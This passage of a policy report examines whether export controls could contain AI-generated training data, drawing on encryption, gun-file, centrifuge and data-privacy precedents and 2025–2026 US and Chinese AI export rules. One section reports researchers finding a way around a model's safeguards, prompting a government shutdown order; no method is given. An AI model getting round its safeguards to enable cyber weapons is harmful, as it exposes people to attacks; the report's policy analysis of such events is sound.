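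Digital files were much harder to contain. Swiss investigators searching the computers of Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich found centrifuge plans and designs for nuclear weapons. David Albright, an American physicist who studies nuclear smuggling, reported in 2008 that some of the designs were for a warhead more compact than the one in Libya's plans, and that copies had turned up on computers in other countries. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but officials later found another set in the federal prosecutors' archive. Nobody has established who else received the designs. The Tinners were convicted in 2012 under a plea agreement and served no more time in prison.

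### How generated data compares

| | PGP | Gun files | Centrifuge drawings | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the file | Anyone online | Over 100,000 downloads in two days | Urenco, its contractors and later Khan's network | Anyone, for public sets; one company, for some private sets |
| Available abroad | Yes | Yes | Only from the network, or after years of research | Yes, if an open model can write an equivalent |
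| Protection as speech in the US | Strong for published source code, with no final ruling | Unsettled | Very little for classified designs | Untested |
| What the user still needed | A personal computer | A printer, plastic and ammunition | Special metals, precision parts and years of practice | An open model and some chips |
| Result | Government relaxed the rule | Files still circulate | Drawings spread, but states intercepted parts | Not yet known |

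Public datasets of reasoning traces are most like PGP. Anyone can copy them, they have many lawful uses, and foreign developers can produce equivalents. In one respect they are even harder to control, because writing a good encryption program in 1991 took an expert, whereas a good open model can write a new set of traces in days.

The gun files are a better comparison for a dataset of software flaws. Most of the code and text around a gun design is harmless, and the Commerce rule controls only files that can go almost directly into a machine. A regulator could draw a similar line between a general lesson on debugging and a record of a working break-in. But an official can test a gun file by loading it into a printer, while training data has no equally simple test because the result depends on the student model.

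A dataset of answers about missile guidance most resembles the centrifuge drawings. A model trained on it might help engineers with the design, but they would still need sensors, motors and materials, which authorities can stop at a port. A dataset on pathogens would fall in between, because its user would need a laboratory and practical skill, but much of the equipment is ordinary.

### Whether free speech blocks a rule

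American companies would almost certainly challenge a licence requirement for generated data as a restriction on speech. They would cite the encryption cases, often summarised as "code is speech". In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed those cases for the Third Circuit and rejected the slogan. In her account, code that only performs a function, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment.

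*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the ruling as setting a new five-factor test. A court considers the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't provide these facts, and the company had declined a chance to add them. The court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. The Shooting Wire's *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) sets out the challengers' view that the ruling conflicts with other appeals courts' rulings.

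Reasoning traces would support arguments on both sides. They consist mainly of ordinary language and mathematics, which a person can read and learn from, so they resemble a textbook more than machine code. But they are mainly used as input to training software, and most buyers will never read more than a sample. Krause mentions an older ruling that distinguished a book about mushrooms, which is pure expression, from an aeronautical chart, which is a technical tool. A training set could fall into either category, depending on who receives it.

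A data vendor could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers, and wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause reads that decision narrowly, as about a law that targeted marketing messages the state disliked, but another court might not. None of these cases involves text written by a model, though a company could probably still claim protection for its choice of what to select and publish, as an editor can for an anthology of other people's work.

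Much would depend on how the rule treats publication. Guha and colleagues published their dataset with a paper explaining how they made it, and a rule requiring them to get a licence first would face the objections that Fletcher raised in Bernstein's case. Clear criteria, a firm deadline and a right to appeal to a court would answer some of those objections. The government would still have to meet the test in *Junger* and show that the rule actually reduces a harm, which would be very hard for mathematics traces that anyone abroad can regenerate.

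Private transfers are easier to restrict than publication, which is unfortunate for non-proliferation because publication reaches everyone rather than one recipient. John Roth's conviction for sharing drone data without a licence stood, while the encryption plaintiffs won their rulings as academics who wanted to publish. A company selling an unpublished file to a foreign military laboratory would have a much weaker First Amendment claim than they did. The First Amendment binds only American governments, so other countries could adopt stricter rules, but a file published lawfully in the United States would still be available to their residents.

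### What the recipient still needs

Supporters of controls could accept that files leak and rely on the recipient lacking other things needed to use them. This worked fairly well for centrifuges. Iran had the drawings in 1987 but didn't announce its first low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel until 2006. Some of the delay came from politics and changing priorities, but building reliable machines was hard even with a full set of plans. Pakistan moved faster, with Khan in charge and European companies willing to sell it parts. The drawings saved each buyer years of research, but every later purchase gave intelligence agencies another chance to detect the program.

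Someone who receives a training set needs much less. Open models supply the background knowledge that Khan supplied in person, so computing power is the only physical input left. How much it restricts the recipient depends on their goal. The s1 student model was trained in less than half an hour on 16 chips. Training a model of that size on a set as large as DeepSeek's would take about two weeks on the same chips, if training time grows in proportion to the number of examples. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's own models would take about a year, assuming it could run on 16 chips, which is doubtful for models of that size. A chip shortage would therefore hardly affect someone who only wants to copy existing skills from a file, but it would matter a good deal to a laboratory that wants to surpass the teacher model. This is the main reason to keep chip controls alongside any rule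 on data. Running the finished model for many users also takes chips, but a small group doing specialised work may not need many.

Chips also reveal less about a buyer's purpose than centrifuge parts do. An order for thousands of rotors made of special steel has few innocent explanations, while a company that buys 16 chips could be doing almost anything. Investigators learned from the BBC China's cargo what Libya was building, but they would learn very little from a comparable cargo of chips.

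### A dataset inside a few laboratories

The comparison with PGP depends on the data already being public, and the most valuable data usually isn't. A leading AI company may hold millions of rollouts from an unreleased model, on tasks its own staff designed. Few people have copies, no foreign model can write an equivalent, and the company doesn't want to publish them. Such data is more like Urenco's drawings than like PGP, and the free-speech objection hardly applies. The failure of the encryption controls therefore doesn't show that controls on private data would fail too.

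The centrifuge case gives less reason to think the file would stay private. The Dutch lost the drawings through one translator, Khan, who had permission to be in the building. He had to copy or remember technical documents over weeks, whereas an engineer today might copy a small dataset in seconds. Urenco's customers also couldn't learn how its centrifuges worked from the uranium they bought, but a customer who buys a model's answers receives the raw material for a training set. The company can hide the full reasoning traces and block suspicious accounts, but the answers alone have some value, and the Chinese teams in the Reuters review trained models on such material.

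If the file did leak, its recipient would need far less than Libya did, as the GPU figures show. The recipient would not need parts made in a factory like the one in Malaysia and delivered by ship. Intelligence agencies might still learn of the leak from an informant, as they did with Khan's network, but they would have no shipment of parts to seize.

However, AI-generated training data tends to lose its value sooner than centrifuge designs do, which helps those trying to protect it. Iran was still running machines based on Urenco's early designs decades after Khan took them, because a working centrifuge stays useful for a very long time. Traces from a leading model lose much of their value once an open model can write better ones, as happened to the original s1 set. A company may therefore not need to keep a dataset secret for more than a year, unless it contains dangerous facts that don't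 go out of date.

The best protection for such a file is probably security inside the company, similar to the technology control plans that the Law Reform Institute recommends. A licence requirement would add a penalty for selling the file abroad and give companies a reason to adopt such plans. The requirement would have added little at Almelo, where the law already forbade what Khan did but officials failed to enforce it in time.

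## Why data-transfer and localization laws have leaked

Laws on personal data cover far more of the files that cross borders than controls on weapons secrets do, including customer lists, medical records and the logs of every popular app, so governments have much more experience of enforcing them. The European Union, Russia, China and the United States have each tried a different method. The files these laws cover are easy to copy, as AI-generated training data is.

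A data-transfer or localization law leaks when data still reaches the people or governments that lawmakers wanted to keep it from. Most of these laws let data leave on certain conditions, and a transfer that meets them isn't a leak.

### Europe's standard contracts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, covers information about identifiable people but doesn't require companies to keep it in Europe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three grounds for sending it elsewhere: a European Commission decision that the destination protects personal data adequately, safeguards put in place by the sender, or one of a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) counted 15 countries and territories with adequacy decisions in May 2025, including the United States and Japan but not China.

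For other destinations, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. The foreign recipient agrees to protect the data roughly as EU law would, and no regulator has to approve the transfer first. The weakness is that the contract doesn't bind the recipient's government.

In two cases brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU-US data-transfer arrangement called Safe Harbour in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. It did so because American surveillance law gave the authorities wide access to Europeans' data and gave Europeans no effective way to object. The second judgment, known as Schrems II, left the standard contractual clauses in force (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020),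 but it made the sender responsible for checking whether the law of the destination undermines them. If it does, the sender must add protections, or stop the transfer if those aren't enough.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, then recommended six steps for exporters. According to *The Future of International Data Transfers* (2024), the first is to know all their transfers, including onward transfers. A company can do this only to the extent that its recipients tell it the truth about where they send the data.

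Data kept flowing to the United States under the standard clauses. The Irish regulator eventually found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had been sending users' data there unlawfully. In May 2023 it ordered Meta to stop and fined it €1.2 billion, the largest fine of its kind according to The Irish Times' *TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025). Two months later, before Meta had to comply, the Commission approved a third EU-US arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, so the transfers never stopped, although the court had struck down their original legal basis three years before.

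In *Automating the GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers*, Guamán, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) ran 10,080 popular free Android apps and compared where each sent personal data with what its privacy policy said. They found that 56% potentially broke the GDPR's transfer rules. Many of these apps may only have failed to tell users about an otherwise lawful transfer, so the figure is better evidence of poor compliance than of leakage.

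*Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found much better results. In August and September 2022, the team loaded popular websites through home connections in 19 EU countries and located the servers that responded. On average, only 2.3% of the servers were in countries without an adequacy decision. The team suggests that companies comply by default because they like to host content close to their users. The law may therefore explain only part of the result. The method finds only the servers that respond to a user's browser, so it can't detect a copy that someone makes afterwards or an employee abroad who opens the database.

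The Data Privacy Framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). It survived a first challenge in September 2025, but Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has appealed to the Court of Justice. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. This is a problem because that agency enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counts 259 references to the agency in the European Commission's decision and wants the decision withdrawn (noyb, 2026, *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). EU and US officials maintain that enforcement hasn't changed. If the Court of Justice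 strikes down this arrangement too, companies will probably fall back on standard contracts, as they did in 2020.

### TikTok's engineers in China

The European case most relevant to generated data involves TikTok, which stored European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States. Engineers at its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could open that data from China. The Irish regulator began an inquiry in September 2021 and treated this access as a transfer to China, although the stored files hadn't moved. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the resulting decision as the first enforcement of data-transfer rules involving China and the first involving remote access.

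TikTok used the standard clauses. Its own assessment had found that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of European protection. But it argued that Chinese authorities could demand only data stored in China, and that this data was stored elsewhere. The Data Protection Commission (2025) replied that when the engineers accessed the data, computers in China were processing it. This is surely right technically, since a computer in Beijing has to receive a record before it can display it.

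On 30 April 2025 the regulator fined TikTok €530 million. Of this, €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that hadn't told users about them. The regulator also gave TikTok six months to comply and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it didn't.

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had maintained that it stored no European data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that a limited amount was on Chinese servers, and it told the regulator in April. It said it had since deleted the data. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July, and McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions that this one included an inspection of TikTok's offices. After three and a half years of investigation, the regulator had found out where the data was only because the company told it. An agency that asked AI developers where their datasets were would have the same problem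 with much smaller datasets.

The order to suspend the transfers hasn't taken effect because TikTok appealed and the High Court paused the order in November 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, the judge considered the evidence of loss to TikTok "robust" but harm to users' rights "far from certain". Ireland's Supreme Court later set a stricter test for such pauses, requiring a strong case that is likely to succeed at trial.

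In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, but it set aside the corrective orders. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and hadn't explained why the company's new privacy measures made no difference to the remedy. The regulator now has to decide again what to order. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (2026) reports that TikTok can keep moving European data to China in the meantime. The court upheld the regulator's right to impose fines and dealt with their amount in a separate judgment on 30 June.

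Nearly five years passed between the start of the inquiry and that judgment. An order that late can still protect personal data, because TikTok's users create more of it every day. It would come too late to stop the transfer of a finished training corpus, which the recipient needs only once and which may be out of date within a year. But it could disrupt a partnership in which one country has to keep sending new rollouts to another.

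TikTok had argued that it only needed to satisfy itself that the data was safe. The court held that a company must be able to demonstrate this with an adequate assessment, and that a regulator can act on a gap in the assessment without studying the foreign law itself. If the same principle applied to AI-generated training data, the exporter would have to show that the recipient was acceptable, and the government wouldn't have to prove that the recipient was dangerous. That would make regulation easier, but only if the government knew who the exporter was.

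### Russia's local copy

Since September 2015, Russia's Federal Law 242-FZ has required anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in databases inside Russia. The law originally allowed companies to keep copies abroad as well. The communications ministry explained that the primary database had to be in Russia, but a company could then send a copy to a foreign database under the ordinary transfer rules.

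The law therefore ensured that the Russian authorities could reach a copy, which critics suspected was its main purpose. It did much less to keep copies out of foreign hands. Requiring a domestic copy adds nothing to non-proliferation, which depends on preventing foreign copies because even one defeats the control completely.

The best-known case is LinkedIn, which had no servers in Russia. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, took it to court. LinkedIn lost in August 2016 and again on appeal that November, and internet providers blocked the site within days. The block ended most of LinkedIn's business in Russia, but it did not remove the profiles already on its servers abroad. Russians could also still reach the site through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

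Facebook and Twitter also kept Russian users' data abroad and stayed online for years. In 2019 Russian courts fined each of them 3,000 roubles, then less than $50, for failing to tell Roskomnadzor how they planned to comply. A new law that December raised the maximum fine to 6 million roubles for a first offence and 18 million for a repeat. In February 2020 a court fined the two companies 4 million roubles each, about $63,000, which was still trivial for businesses of their size. Russia blocked both in March 2022 for reasons related to its invasion of Ukraine, not data storage.

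Russia later tightened the rules. Since March 2023, companies have had to notify Roskomnadzor before sending personal data abroad, and it can forbid the transfer. Since July 2025, they have not been allowed to use foreign databases when collecting Russian citizens' data. A company can apparently still send a copy abroad later if it follows the notification procedure, so even the stricter rules control where data is first stored more than where it ends up.

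A duty to keep a local copy of generated data might also help investigators trace leaks, though it wouldn't prevent them. If developers had to deposit each corpus, or a digital fingerprint of it, with a government office, investigators who seized a file abroad could check whether it matched. Light editing would defeat an exact fingerprint, so the office would need the text itself, and its archive would become an attractive target for spies.

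### China's assessments of important data

China requires official permission before certain data leaves the country. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications companies, to store personal information and "important data" inside China and to pass a security assessment before exporting either. The Data Security Law of 2021 extended controls on important data to other organisations. Detailed rules on the assessments followed in September 2022.

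Those rules define important data as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained or used it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the data describes a person, so a set of missile measurements or software flaws could qualify even if a model wrote every record. Of the four concepts, this one is the closest to what a control on generated data would need.

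The assessment is demanding on paper. The company examines the purpose of the transfer, the recipient's security and the law of the recipient's country, and then sends its findings and the contract to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Official guidance treats data stored in China as exported if someone abroad can view or download it, so the Chinese rules covered remote access from the start.

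Hardly anyone knew which data counted as important. Ministries and local governments were supposed to draw up catalogues, but most were slow to do so. Cautious companies had to apply for permission they might not need, and foreign businesses complained about the cost and delay.

In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed its rules on data exports. A company no longer has to treat data as "important" unless an authority has notified the company or published the category. The new rules also exempt transfers necessary for bookings, cross-border purchases and managing staff, as well as transfers of non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year. Companies need a full assessment to transfer such information about more than one million people a year. Free-trade zones can publish their own lists of restricted data, and companies can export anything not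 on a zone's list from that zone without these procedures.

Permission is also fairly easy to get. The Cyberspace Administration reported that by March 2025 it had assessed 44 applications to export important data and rejected seven. It allowed about 64% of the individual data items in the 44 applications. These figures exclude any important data exported without an application.

In 2025, Chinese police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customers' information to its headquarters in France without an assessment or either of the permitted alternatives, a standard contract and a certification. The police had investigated because of a data breach earlier that year. Without the breach, they might never have noticed a routine transfer within one company.

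Storing data inside the country doesn't protect it from theft either. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered records from a Shanghai police database that supposedly covered a billion people. Reporters called some of the people in the published sample and confirmed that their details were real. China's assessments couldn't have prevented this, because they review only the transfers that someone applies to make.

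Under the 2024 rules, a generated dataset without personal information can normally leave China unless an authority has designated that kind of data as important. An authority could make that designation at any time without a new law. China's draft export controls of October 2026 instead address training data through the models that developers train on it.

### The American bulk data rule

Until recently, the United States had few limits on selling personal data abroad. In 2023 a team at Duke University bought records about American military personnel from data brokers for as little as 12 cents each, partly through a website with an Asian domain name. The brokers did few checks on the buyers.

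The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025 as 28 CFR Part 202. It protects national security more than privacy, so it applies even if the people in the data have consented. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to "covered persons", such as companies that these countries own and people who work for them.

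The restrictions apply to "bulk" data, and the threshold depends on how sensitive the data is. Best Law Firms gives most of these figures:

| Data about Americans | Threshold for "bulk" |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological profiles, such as proteins, and biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
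| Linked identifiers, such as names with account numbers | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types, the lowest threshold applies. The count includes all deals between the same two parties over twelve months, so a seller can't avoid the rule by splitting up a file. A threshold for generated data would need a similar provision.

The rule covers anonymised and encrypted data, so a seller can't avoid it by removing names. The Justice Department reasoned that a foreign adversary could still use such data to identify individuals or model sensitive behaviour. The GDPR, by contrast, stops applying to data once nobody can reasonably identify the people in it.

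The rule prohibits data brokerage, which includes selling data or licensing access to it. It restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements that would give a covered person access to the data. A company can enter into these agreements if it meets federal security requirements. According to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"*, it must also commission annual audits and keep records for at least ten years. The rule prohibits all four types of deal for bulk genomic and similar biological data.

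The rule also covers onward transfer. Morrison Foerster's *An Unprecedented Cross Border Data Regulatory Regime* (2025) explains that a US company selling bulk data to any foreign business partner must contractually forbid the partner from passing the data to a country of concern. Companies have changed their contracts accordingly. Adagio's *US DPA Attachment 2* bars the foreign recipient from selling, sublicensing or leasing the data to such countries or to covered persons. The American seller must report any breach it learns about, but a dishonest buyer in a third country has no reason to disclose one.

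The rule also addresses AI models. In an example that the law firm Jackson Lewis quotes, the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans, then licenses it worldwide, including to its parent company. If the subsidiary knows or should know that users can get the chatbot to reproduce the health data it was trained on, the licence is a prohibited transaction, even though the subsidiary transfers no data files.

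In a second example, an American online gambling company uses an algorithm to find impulsive customers. The rule treats it as evasion if a Chinese-owned subsidiary licenses the algorithm so that its parent can extract the personal identifiers in the training data.

In both examples, the violation is that someone can recover personal data from the model. This reasoning doesn't apply if the parent company learns from the chatbot how to diagnose a disease but can't recover any patient's record. A control on generated data would have to cover the ability to diagnose, which the bulk data rule does not restrict.

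The rule exempts many financial services, telecommunications, some clinical research and the routine administration of a corporate group. It is too new for there to be good evidence on how much restricted data still reaches the six countries. Its weakest point is probably resale by foreign buyers, because the seller's contract is often the only safeguard against it.

### Six kinds of leak

The four regimes have leaked, or could leak, in six main ways, and each has an equivalent for generated data.

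| Leak | With personal data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | China doesn't review data that no authority has listed | A sender describes a reasoning set as ordinary business records |
| Remote access | Engineers in China open files in Singapore | A foreign team trains a model where the file is stored |
| Copies | Russia lets a copy leave once the first is in a Russian database | A laboratory sends one copy and keeps another |
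| Intermediaries | A buyer in a third country resells American data | A company outside the agreement passes the file on |
| Derived data | A chatbot reproduces its training records | A second model rewrites the traces |
| Weak enforcement | Russian courts fine Facebook less than $50 | An agency learns of the export after training has finished |

Remote access could be the hardest of these gaps to close. A Chinese laboratory could rent a server in Europe, train its model there on a restricted corpus, and take home only the finished weights, so the corpus would never leave Europe. A rule would therefore have to cover the trained model and count training access as an export, as the Irish regulator did with the engineers' access.

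Removing every trace of real people from a medical dataset usually solves the privacy problem, and regulators encourage companies to do it. But a set of mathematical reasoning traces may teach a student model just as well after a second model rewrites it, so a definition of AI-generated training data would have to include rewritten copies.

Privacy laws can also tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a non-proliferation rule, which a single leak may defeat. If 98% of companies protect their customers' data, most customers are safe. Suppose instead that 50 laboratories hold the same dangerous dataset and that each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

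1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64, or 64%

The way to improve these odds is to let fewer laboratories hold the file. With five holders, the chance falls to about 10%.

### Why generated data usually falls outside privacy law

The GDPR applies only if someone could identify a person from the data, which can depend on who receives it. Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* (2026) reports on a case about German websites that loaded fonts from Google, which made each visitor's browser automatically send an IP address to the United States. In November 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice concluded that such an address can be personal data if the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the visitor. Worked proofs about prime numbers identify nobody, no matter who receives them, so a company in Paris can send a million of them to Beijing without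 a standard contract.

The American rule leads to the same result. Its definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, even if the data is a trade secret. The rule would therefore allow a company to sell its most valuable private rollouts to a Chinese buyer, although other export controls might apply. The rule's thresholds wouldn't work for these datasets either, because they are based on the number of people the data describes, which here is zero. Legislators could add dataset sales to the law, as some proposals would, but they would first have to decide what the thresholds should measure instead.

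Some generated data contains personal information. For example, a software agent that works through a customer's mailbox may copy names and messages into its rollout. European transfer rules apply to those records until the company removes the personal details.

Privacy law gives developers a reason to use more generated data, and it does little to control where that data goes. McCann FitzGerald's review of the Irish privacy regulator's work in 2025 mentions an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok models. The regulator also made Meta and LinkedIn improve their safeguards before training on user data. These cases concern posts that people wrote. A company that trains on posts invented by a model instead avoids much of this scrutiny.

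### What the laws changed

The laws did change how large companies store data. TikTok built data centres in Dublin and elsewhere in Europe under a programme called Project Clover. Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a state-owned company in Guizhou province in 2018, and Tesla set up a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 for the data its cars collect in China. The companies would probably not have made these expensive changes without legal pressure.

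TikTok and Apple complied because they had something to lose. The EU can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and China can shut it out of an enormous market. LinkedIn had less to lose in Russia and gave up its business there rather than comply. An AI developer with many European or American customers is exposed in the same way as TikTok and Apple. A military laboratory isn't, and neither is a small data broker that can close and reopen under another name.

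The laws also made companies list their transfers, assess foreign laws in writing and name recipients in contracts. TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law became some of the strongest evidence against it. A government could likewise require AI developers to record which training sets they send abroad, who receives them and which model generated them. Such records could supply proof of knowledge in a case about generated data, as a signed contract and two warnings did in the case that convicted John Roth.

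Smaller companies would find record-keeping harder to afford than TikTok did, but it's a much lighter burden than a licence for every dataset. A developer could keep one entry for each large or sensitive transfer, with random audits for completeness. The audits matter because a list based only on the company's word would have missed the European data on TikTok's Chinese servers.

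## American and Chinese export rules for AI models, 2025 to 2026

The United States and China have both written export rules for the AI models that produce generated data and learn from it, but neither has a rule written specifically for the data. An American rule of January 2025 defined the models it covered by computing power, while part of a Chinese draft of October 2026 defines them by the data they were trained on. In June 2026, the US government's use of export controls took two American models offline worldwide.

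### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the last full week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use items, to cover the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put this threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry affected no existing model.

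Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories. Companies from those places could receive the weights without a licence if they met security requirements. The rule also exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies, who would otherwise have needed licences under the deemed-export rule.

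BIS based its threshold on computing power because it tends to rise with a model's performance and because developers fix a computing budget before training starts. It chose 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. It expected that even one leak would be almost impossible to reverse, since anyone can copy weights with basic computer equipment.

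Open models were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result private without a licence, provided the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) The largest student model that DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples used at most about 1/5,000 of that limit.

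### How the rule counted generated data

The rule's definition of training operations left out "the collection and curation of the input training data". On its own, this would have let a developer use another model to write any amount of training data without adding to the count. But a technical note to the entry made an exception:

1. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data written by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on writing that data.
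2. If the weights of the model that wrote the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it.

Suppose that closed model B took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and that 15% of these used unpublished data from closed model A:

- Training B: 3 × 10^25
- Writing the data: 0.2 × 10^25
- Training A: 9 × 10^25
- Total: 12.2 × 10^25, or 1.22 × 10^26

B would need a licence, even though its own training came to less than a third of the threshold. If A were an open model, the total would be only 3.2 × 10^25. If A's data accounted for 8% of B's training, or if someone had published the data, only B's own 3 × 10^25 would count.

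The note also applied across generations of models. In BIS's example, model A generates data for models B and C, which then generate data for model D. A's training counts once towards D's total, even though D may not have been trained on any of A's data. Few official rules have come this close to treating generated data as carrying the ability of the model that produced it.

However, the 10% condition would have missed the small files that raised scores on the AIME. Training on the s1 set took at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations. By the note's formula of six operations per weight per token, a student with 32 billion weights reaches ten times that number in its first 1.3 billion tokens of training. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, so the s1 set would account for a tiny fraction of 1% of total operations. The share of training operations reflects how long a model trained on a file and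 is a poor measure of how much it learned from it.

Developers would also have had trouble applying the note. A laboratory that bought a dataset would have needed to know which model wrote it and how many operations it took to train that model, a number AI companies rarely publish. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether several closed teacher models that each supplied 6% of the training would count together.

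The note controlled only the student model's weights. The entry did not require an American company to get a licence before sending the dataset to Beijing. If a laboratory there trained a model on the data using chips covered by American rules, another part of the framework extended the weights control to that model. To enforce that control, BIS would have had to find out about the training and persuade the Chinese laboratory to apply for an American licence.

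On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement, which explains why parts of the rule were still in the regulations more than a year later. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentions that the administration promised a replacement.

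### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration's first export control on a model was a private letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic. The company received the order on 12 June 2026. It covered Anthropic's two newest models, including Fable 5, which had been available for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as a ban on access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

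The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had found a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

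On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on the same day, also at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

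The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. That claim is too strong for a model that runs on its owner's servers. Anthropic could cut off every user within hours because nobody else had the weights. The argument fits datasets much better, because a company can't cut off access to one it has already sold.

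The order also did nothing about answers that customers had already saved. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, one connection would need about 44 hours to generate a thousand examples of 8,000 tokens each, and ten connections would need under five. A customer could therefore have collected a set the size of s1 between Tuesday and Friday, although the full reasoning traces might have been hidden. The order named the two models but not their outputs, so it gave no clear ground for stopping an American customer from emailing such a file abroad the following week.

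### Whether access to a model is an export

The order matters for generated data mainly because of its legal theory that answering a foreign customer's question is an export of the model. If that theory is correct, the government can already limit how foreigners collect training data from American models. Otherwise, Congress would probably have to grant that power.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the government uses to inform one company that it needs a licence and which takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other is a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that covers all foreigners, including Canadians.

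BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives, which evidently thought this left a gap in the law, passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. On 23 June, an American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

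Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that access to a model might amount to a release of the model, because a foreign laboratory that can question it can train a copy on its answers. The essay doubts this argument. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay reasons that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access to a model a release.

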